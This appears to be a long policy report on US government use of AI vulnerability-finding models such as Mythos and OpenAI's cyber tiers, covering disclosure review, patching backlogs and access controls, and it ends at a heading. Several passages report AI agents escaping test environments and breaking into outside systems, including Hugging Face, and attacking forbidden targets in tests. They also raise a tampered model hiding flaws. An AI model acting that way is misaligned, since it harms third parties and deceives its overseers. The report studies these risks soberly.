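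The charter's rules do not depend on how an agency found a flaw, so one that Mythos finds should go through the same review as one that an analyst finds. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened in the Microsoft tests, because the officials who described the tests did not name any flaws that could be matched to later patches.

Some findings would fall outside the process. The charter excludes poor configuration, such as a server that accepts a default password, and the test on classified systems may have found many problems of that kind. It also exempts flaws found in security research that an agency intends to disclose quickly. Finally, it allows for agreements with outside partners that restrict what the government may disclose. When such an agreement applies, the agency keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it to the board's chair, and the full board doesn't decide whether to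 disclose it. If Anthropic's classified contract includes a secrecy term, some findings might therefore bypass the ordinary review. A term requiring the NSA to report flaws in widely used software would instead favour defenders.

The process was designed to handle a small number of flaws. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 through it, including ten first reviewed in earlier years. The government does not publish how many it kept secret. Anthropic's searches had produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws by November 2026. If the NSA's searches produced a hundredth as many, the board would have to consider about ten times as many flaws as the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023.

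Each case requires expert judgement about a product's users, its likely attackers and its intelligence value, and few people can make that judgement. The board normally meets once a month, so a disputed flaw can easily take several weeks. If Anthropic found the same flaw in one of its own searches, its new 30-day target for severe flaws could lead the product's maker to release a patch before the board voted.

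A larger volume of suspected flaws also makes it easier for an agency to delay submitting those it might want to use. A model can produce hundreds of them, and the charter does not make clear how firmly an agency must confirm a flaw before submitting it. An agency could therefore leave promising ones unconfirmed for months without breaking any explicit rule.

*After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will find so many flaws. Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, so he knows the older system well. A simple change would be to disclose flaws in widely used software automatically and save the full review for the few that an agency asks to keep secret. The agency would have to argue for secrecy within a fixed time, and a backlog would lead to more disclosure. Intelligence officials would probably object that a rushed decision could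 give away a valuable source.

Faster disclosure would also add to the backlog of reported flaws that haven't been patched. The government has a separate programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought officials had promised too much for the programme, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

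### Whether offensive use breaks Anthropic's terms

The NSA seems to have had more than one arrangement with Anthropic, so whether Anthropic's terms allow a given use depends on which arrangement covers it. The tests on classified systems ran under Project Glasswing, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*. A red team that breaks into the NSA's own network to repair it is well within Glasswing's defensive purpose, but using Glasswing access to break into a Chinese ministry would not be.

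Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations in January, and neither of the company's two bans covered them. The limit that officials described in the NSA's classified contract concerns Americans' data. If the contract otherwise follows the earlier policy, the NSA can use Mythos against foreign networks without breaching it. The presence of Anthropic's engineers also makes a secret breach less likely, since a company is unlikely to send staff to help with work it forbids.

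The reported offensive work may have begun before the contract took effect, since officials were still calling the contract unfinished in late May and the reports appeared about two weeks later. If so, the work needed some other permission. Anthropic could have given it privately, and the "prior arrangements" that Defense One mentions may have included it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic raises a separate legal problem, which Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) calls "murky". Wiles's authorisation shows that the White House approved of the NSA's use, but not which legal exception covered it.

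Offensive use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public reasons for restricting the model than with the company's contracts. In April, Anthropic presented the restriction as a way to give defenders a head start. According to Small Wars Journal, that position conflicts with placing staff at a signals intelligence agency. Anthropic could reply that it was worried about criminals and hostile states, and that an agency under American law is neither. That reply would be consistent with its earlier usage policy. But the April announcement gave readers little reason to expect that the company might help an intelligence agency prepare to attack foreign networks.

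The conflict would worsen if the NSA used Mythos to find a Windows flaw and kept it secret. Microsoft joined Glasswing as a launch partner to find flaws in its own products, so Anthropic's model would be helping one customer exploit a weakness in another's software. However, Microsoft has the same model and might find and patch the flaw before the NSA had much chance to use it.

Anthropic normally cannot monitor its models on a classified network, so its engineers inside the NSA may be its best means of learning how the agency uses Mythos. Engineers with security clearances could see some of the work directly, but secrecy law would limit what they could tell their managers at Anthropic. Their presence also makes it harder for Anthropic to say that its role ends when it delivers the model, as it told the California court about Claude Gov. If the engineers adapt Mythos for intrusions, the company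 shares responsibility for how well those intrusions work and for any damage they cause.

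## Finding and patching flaws in military and civilian federal systems

On 12 May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, announced that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch software flaws across the government. At the same time, the department was rushing to remove Anthropic's other products, Stone reported for Reuters. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Michael said the same day that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War".

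### How Michael justified the deployment

Michael had been more cautious at the start of the month. On 1 May he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. He said agencies were evaluating the model, not deploying it, according to a Register story listed by the news aggregator Pulse Augur. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* quotes him telling reporters at the Pentagon that the government was in a "testing and evaluation period".

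The change from evaluating to deploying may be smaller than it sounds. The word "deploying" came from Reuters. Michael said on 12 May that agencies would use Mythos to find and patch their flaws, but also that they were using such models "to figure out what they can do". In August, officials still called the NSA's use experimental. The Pentagon may therefore have been running trials that fixed some real flaws, rather than a department-wide programme.

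Michael argued mainly that the work was urgent, because models like Mythos help defenders patch old flaws faster and attackers exploit them faster. He wanted the government to fix its own systems, and help rural hospitals and wastewater plants fix theirs, before adversaries had the same ability. Anthropic had given much the same reason for restricting the model. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said at the same event that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability" for national security.

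Michael also argued that Mythos was "a different product in some ways" and probably different from the company. This is hard to reconcile with his March memorandum, which described the company itself as the danger, and with the government's later argument that Anthropic might poison a future model. If someone had tampered with Mythos, it could fail to report certain flaws, and people who checked only the flaws it reported would not notice the omissions. Running another company's model on the same code would reduce that risk. Michael planned to use OpenAI's models in the same way, though he did not describe this as a precaution against Anthropic.

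He also played down how much the Pentagon needed Anthropic. He said on 7 May that Mythos was "just slightly ahead" and that he expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to have similar models within about a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*.

### Whether Mythos has a formal exemption

The Pentagon's 180-day removal order allows exemptions, and Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who issued it, reserved the power to grant them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The work must be mission-critical, directly support national security operations and have no viable alternative, and the unit must submit a plan for reducing the risk. Davies wrote that she would authorise exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according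 to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

Davies reissued the order on 2 April and moved the deadline from 2 to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two versions and found them almost identical, except that the second no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. She probably dropped that description because Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier. The new version presumably kept the exemption procedure.

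No official appears to have publicly confirmed that Mythos has such an exemption. In April, the Pentagon could easily have argued that it had no alternative to the model. That argument became harder to make in early May, when OpenAI announced a competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Michael was telling audiences that more would follow.

The permission may also have come from the White House. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict the government's use of their AI, but allows limited waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) took the waiver to cover the NSA's use of Mythos, which the president's chief of staff had already approved. But the memorandum came more than three weeks after Michael's announcement, and neither it nor the chief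 of staff's approval clearly covers patching elsewhere in the Pentagon. In an August New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Pentagon official still described the order to purge Anthropic as absolute, while senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

The department has gone much further in removing Anthropic's other models. Officials said in August that close to 100% of military systems that had used Claude Gov had switched to another company's model. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

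In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products and remove them by 1 September, but within a month the Air Force told contractors to wait. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude. Searching for such links is slow, and it probably occupied some of the technical staff who would otherwise have been patching flaws.

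### Civilian agencies wait for access

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing for them to use the model. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote that the office was working with AI companies and intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, lists Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State among the recipients of his message. Barbaccia promised more information within weeks but did not promise access or give a date for it. Officials do not seem to have explained since what the safeguards were or how the modified version would differ.

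Three days later, a budget office spokesperson said there was no policy process on the subject and that the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the Treasury secretary had urged Wall Street leaders to search their own systems with it, while the Treasury was still asking for access.

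Federal CIO Barbaccia said on 28 April that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). He may have meant only civilian agencies, since Axios had reported nine days earlier that the NSA was using it. He had seen only laboratory results and doubted they would carry over to a network with alarms and human defenders. He also pointed out that an attacker can exploit some flaws only for a few billionths of a second while a computer starts up. An agency with limited staff has to decide which systems matter most before deciding which flaws to fix.

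By June, technology chiefs at several agencies were frustrated. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026), five people familiar with the matter complained about the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office coordinating access. One described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, although Judge Lin's injunction had lifted Trump's ban in March. Another had heard nothing from the office about Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the technology chiefs directly in early May.

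A more cautious source told the outlet that the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The source also said Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. Some technology chiefs had stopped waiting and were working with private companies to patch faster, which would help no matter which model found the flaws.

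### CISA's search of government code

CISA was an obvious agency to receive Mythos, because it can run one search for many agencies. By 11 June, officials were considering having it scan agencies' networks with the model, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). The government then restricted Anthropic's newest models, and was lifting the restrictions by 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

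On 6 July Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws (summarised in The Next Web's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, 2026). One source said the work belonged to CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests agencies' security and runs hacking exercises. Two said the team had already found many flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had searched or how serious the flaws were, and neither CISA nor Anthropic confirmed the work.

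The team was searching code repositories, where developers keep a program's source code and the history of its changes. Searching a repository is safer than scanning a live network, because the model can work on a copy and cannot interrupt a service. But it misses problems that exist only in the running system, such as a weak password or a server nobody updated.

CISA also cannot fix most of the flaws it finds, because the code belongs to other agencies, and they or their contractors have to change it. If the team sends a department several hundred findings at once, the department faces the same problem as the open-source maintainers who received thousands of reports from Anthropic.

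### AI agents on the Army's network

Patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. Jackson Reed, who founded a security start-up, told Defense One that AI tools could find and fix flaws but missed lateral movement, in which an intruder moves between machines. Reed has an interest in saying this because he is developing a product to detect such attacks, but defenders do need to look for intruders as well as flaws.

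Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is building AI agents for several kinds of defensive work. In April it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians led by a colonel. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) gives an account of the task force's progress from Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head. The task force began with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and by October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks and search them for intruders.

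The agents first train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment. People check what they do and retrain them before letting them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Eubank said the command treats each agent like a new human operator and gives it more freedom as it improves. He said no agent had "strayed" by October, but the agents had narrow tasks and close supervision, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave with more freedom. By September, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

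Eubank did not name the models behind the agents. They are very unlikely to include Claude, given the Pentagon's ban. The department has agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks, but the Army may not use their models for network defence. The Army has received more than 100 proposals for Project Griffin, which is meant to produce a larger group of defensive agents. In October it was about to announce two winners.

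### Why repair takes longer than discovery

Suppose a model flags a possible flaw in a personnel database that would let one employee read another's records. Someone who knows the system has to confirm the flaw, because a check elsewhere in the code may already prevent it. A programmer then writes or reviews a patch. Other staff test it on a copy of the database, together with the payroll and pension programs that depend on it. They schedule a time to take the database offline, install the patch, and keep the old version ready in case something breaks. A model can help with most of these steps, but agency staff have to decide when payroll can be interrupted.

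The agency may also depend on someone else for the patch. Only Microsoft can release a patch for Windows, so an agency that finds a Windows flaw has to wait or reduce the danger by, for example, switching off the affected feature. For its own software, the agency may need the contractor who wrote the code long ago. If nobody maintains the program, replacing it may be the only lasting fix.

Such old systems are a large part of the Pentagon's problem. DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos, the Pentagon’s cyber policy chief* reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, said patching would have to take minutes or seconds instead of days or weeks, but that the department's many old systems and postponed upgrades made this difficult. Michael hoped that AI could repair decades of neglected code. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's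 cyber defence command, said in September that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. He wants it to treat a network like a tank or an aircraft, as something that needs maintenance to work. He also said that the number of zero-days had risen tenfold.

Stanton doubts that speed is always worth the risk. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes his example of an infantryman under fire who relies on a radio at the far end of the network. An agent could cut off the radio by changing a setting that its operators do not understand. He will not allow an agent on his network unless its users know what it is doing, and he suggests testing changes first on a digital twin, a software copy of the network.

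Sumedh Thakar takes the opposite view in Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it’s scary'* (2026). His company, Qualys, sells automatic patching tools, and he says customers have to get over their fear of using them. He thinks a 30-day patching deadline has in effect shrunk to 30 hours, or even three hours, because AI helps attackers turn new patches into exploits.

The risk of automatic patching depends on the machine. An agency can patch a thousand office laptops automatically, starting with a small group and undoing the change if something fails. If a patch does fail, some people lose a morning's work. On a network that carries orders to troops, people could die if a patch fails or if an enemy exploits a flaw that was left unpatched.

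More staff would help, but the Pentagon is short of them. In November Mark Gorak, who helps manage its cyber workforce, put the shortage at 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). The department is making AI training mandatory for all its cybersecurity staff, which should let each person check more findings but may also increase the number they receive.

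### An illustrative backlog

A hypothetical agency's software contains 6,000 undiscovered flaws, and nobody adds new ones. An AI model finds 500 a month, but the staff can repair only 200, so the backlog grows by 300 a month. After a year the model has found every flaw, and the staff need another 18 months to repair the remaining 3,600.

| | Found per month | Repaired per month | Largest backlog | Time until all are repaired |
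|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 200 | 3,600 | 30 months |
| Discovery twice as fast | 1,000 | 200 | 4,800 | 30 months |
| Repair twice as fast | 500 | 400 | 1,200 | 15 months |

A better model that only finds flaws faster does not help the agency clear its backlog of unpatched flaws any sooner, because the staff were already too busy to keep up with repairs. Doubling the repair rate halves the time needed to clear it. The agency also has to guard the backlog closely, because it lists ways into the agency's systems.

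Faster discovery still helps if the staff can tell which flaws to repair first. If 5% of the flaws are dangerous, the model in the starting case finds about 25 dangerous ones a month, and the staff can fix them all as they appear. The 3,600 flaws in the backlog would then be the less dangerous ones, if the agency ranked them correctly.

### Patch deadlines

Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's chief information officer in 2025, told the conference where Thakar spoke that existing rules allowed 30 days to patch a flaw, or 15 if it was critical. "You don't have time like that anymore," she said.

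CISA changed the rules for civilian agencies on 10 June. Its new directive gives them three days for the most dangerous flaws and up to 60 days for others, and lets them leave some until the system's next major upgrade. CISA (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system over the internet?
- Are attackers already known to be exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
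- How much control would it give them?

In some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch.

CISA tried the scheme at one large civilian agency. Only 1% of the flaws there fell into the three-day group, and the agency could postpone more than 60% until the next upgrade, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). CISA responded to faster attacks by asking agencies to do less about most flaws so that they could repair the worst ones quickly. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet the longer deadline.

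In late October, CISA gave agencies only until Thursday the 29th to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, which many websites use. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

Because this approach ranks each flaw separately, agencies may postpone fixing some that are dangerous in combination. Stanton warned that AI can combine several seemingly insignificant flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did in the Linux kernel. Agencies could reduce the danger by asking a model to look for such combinations among the flaws they have postponed fixing, but they would need access to a capable model and permission to use it for something close to attack planning.

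The directive binds only civilian agencies, though Butera encouraged everyone else to follow it, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. The Pentagon sets its own rules, so the limits Arrington described may still apply there. Cloud companies that serve the government have until 7 December to adopt matching rules, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. Deadlines also need enforcement, and SecurityWeek noted that an earlier CISA directive required agencies to report their progress on exploited flaws but did not penalise those that missed the deadline.

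### The load in 2026

Agencies are trying to meet these deadlines in a year with far more recorded flaws than any before it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November 2026 that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 by the middle of the month, or over 300 a day. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Each agency runs only some of the affected products, but it has to know which ones, and many agencies have incomplete records of their software.

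Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October). Companies usually deliver many fixes in one update, so an agency doesn't have to install 1,400 separate patches. But a larger update changes more code, so the agency has more to test and a harder time finding the cause if something breaks.

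The share of recorded flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%, so as the number of recorded flaws has doubled since 2025, the number attackers use has roughly doubled too. An agency could safely ignore almost all flaws if it knew in advance which ones attackers would use, and ranking schemes like CISA's are attempts to predict this.

### What agencies have published about their repairs

No federal agency appears to have published how many flaws it has found with Mythos or another AI model, or how many of those it has fixed. The Pentagon has given no totals for the work Michael announced in May. In July The Next Web found no public account of which systems CISA had scanned, how it ranked the findings or what happened to them.

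Agencies have good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret, but they could safely publish totals, as Anthropic does for open-source software. Without these totals, Congress cannot tell whether agencies using Mythos are repairing flaws or mostly adding to a list of unrepaired ones.

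## OpenAI's vetted access for defenders and its Pentagon contract

Emil Michael planned to use OpenAI's models for the same patching work as Mythos. Any US agency can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI vets each applicant and allows only authorised security work. The Pentagon also has a much broader contract, dated 27 February 2026, that lets it use the models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes".

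### How a defender gets access

Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Applicants describe what security work they do, what they want a model for and which account they will use. According to OpenAI's help page of late November, reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could do for security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

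Approved access takes effect only when an administrator switches it on for particular employees or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the employee must also turn it on, or the model refuses as it would for anyone else. Someone who steals the login of an employee outside the security team should therefore gain little.

OpenAI offers two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it. What each tier adds depends on the model.

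| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
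| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. A user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a library for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers, for instance, a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a small vulnerable server to test it on.

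The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even with Trusted Access, but the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prepares the attack and tests it on a local server. For such requests, OpenAI relies on its vetting and on the user's promise to stay within the law.

In August the company measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference to how often Sol completed attack requests. The test did not cover the defensive tasks that OpenAI designed Blue for, so it does not show how useful Blue is for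 that work.

### What stays barred, and how users protect their accounts

In May OpenAI said that its safeguards still blocked approved users from stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, keeping a foothold in a system, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. By August this boundary was less clear. In one of the company's examples, the models were asked for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other models refused. A penetration tester might need such a program to find out what an intruder could take from a company laptop.

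The limits that clearly apply at every tier are contractual. Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers, although security vendors can do so under a separate partner programme. Some technical refusals remain even under Red.

OpenAI has tightened its login rules as its models have improved. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, while organisations could instead confirm that their staff used a login that a fake web page cannot capture. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to the website. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from networks that OpenAI has approved (Riley, 2026,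 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). These measures make stolen access harder to use, but they don't stop an approved employee from misusing their own access.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its best model for security work (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI added higher tiers. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Existing members could move to a higher tier by giving further proof that they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*).

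The specialised models at first differed from the general ones mainly by refusing fewer requests. OpenAI did not expect the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more skilled as well, particularly at finding zero-days and combining exploits. That model found two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protections. But it did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model's shorter reports.

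OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This was more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

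In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, the top level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It released the model in September with exploit creation blocked, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

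OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, but better at long tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model can break into every system.

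### Government applicants and the April briefing

On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defenders, including staff of national security agencies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* quoted a source as saying that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also working with US states. That week it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that it could vet them and sign them up.

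OpenAI had already given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the Commerce Department's AI testing institute and its British counterpart, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The two institutes were to evaluate the model and its safeguards, which is different from using it to protect government networks.

Equal vetting is simple and gives a small city the same route as a large department. It may suit intelligence agencies less well, because they would have to tell a private company how they plan to use the model. The programme's terms also leave little room for spying. An agency can test its own network or, with permission, a contractor's, but a foreign ministry will not have given it permission to break into its computers. Government lawyers might argue that an order under American law is enough authorisation, but that is a strained reading of terms written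 for defenders.

### Broad access or a narrower circle

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), an action plan, explains the company's reasons for wide access. OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread because techniques leak, competitors catch up and open-source models improve. Criminals can already do real harm with mid-range models. OpenAI argues that the United States and its allies have a temporary lead over attackers and should use it to equip as many trusted defenders as possible.

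The plan also rules out unrestricted release. OpenAI wants stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful models, and may reduce a user's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower tier or withdraw access. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the staff to run such a model, so OpenAI intends to reach them through security vendors and programmes that CISA supports. In August, OpenAI allowed companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike to use its models in their own security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

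Anthropic made the case for giving fewer organisations access when it restricted Mythos. Admitting small organisations adds risk, because a local utility will probably guard its accounts less well than a large bank. A narrower programme can also favour organisations whose software many others use, since a patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers protects far more people than one from a hospital.

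OpenAI was right about how quickly leading developers would catch up. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute found that both models were well ahead of the earlier trend. Withholding Mythos could therefore gain only a little time before other leading laboratories caught up. The release of GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence that criminals would soon have an equally good model, because OpenAI also filtered it and monitored its use.

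The point about mid-range models supports both sides. If criminals can do serious damage with them, keeping the best models from the public will not stop those attacks. But defenders can use mid-range models too, and they can find many of the weaknesses these criminals exploit, such as old software and missing patches, without a frontier model.

Some of the best evidence for caution comes from OpenAI's own agents. In July, agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete an assigned task. OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easy targets it isn't allowed to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them, Riley reports.

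Checking a user's identity does not remove this risk, because an honest tester's agent can still attack the wrong system. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary work may be much lower. But OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer on the day it released the better-behaved GPT-6 Cyber to a few. An agency using the older model needs to isolate it from systems it must not touch, as OpenAI recommends.

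Wider access also adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Small organisations might benefit more from a service that installs patches for them than from a model that finds new flaws.

OpenAI's programme announcements from April to August give no count of attacks by vetted users or with stolen vetted accounts. Such a count would help to settle the argument. In practice, the companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic opened three tiers of access in October, while OpenAI limited its newest cyber model to a small group within its most restricted tier. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Shao reports that Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber filters.

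For an agency, the remaining difference is mainly who gets the middle level of access. Individual researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue, which leaves GPT-6.2's ordinary safeguards in place. OpenAI has broadened access to its older models while restricting sensitive work with its newest ones, consistent with the plan's principle of stronger vetting for stronger models.

### The contract of 27 February

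OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

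The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment.

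The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as these clauses. The Pentagon reaches the models only through a cloud service, where OpenAI runs and updates its own filters. OpenAI does not install models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

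The Pentagon also confirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement (Cygnus, 2026, *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*). Those agencies would need a new agreement. The exclusion may have reassured people worried about surveillance, but the NSA also protects the government's most sensitive networks. In May, officials cited the exclusion as one reason the NSA needed Mythos. A narrower exclusion could have barred the NSA from using the models to collect intelligence while letting its defenders search American systems for flaws.

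### Whether OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon

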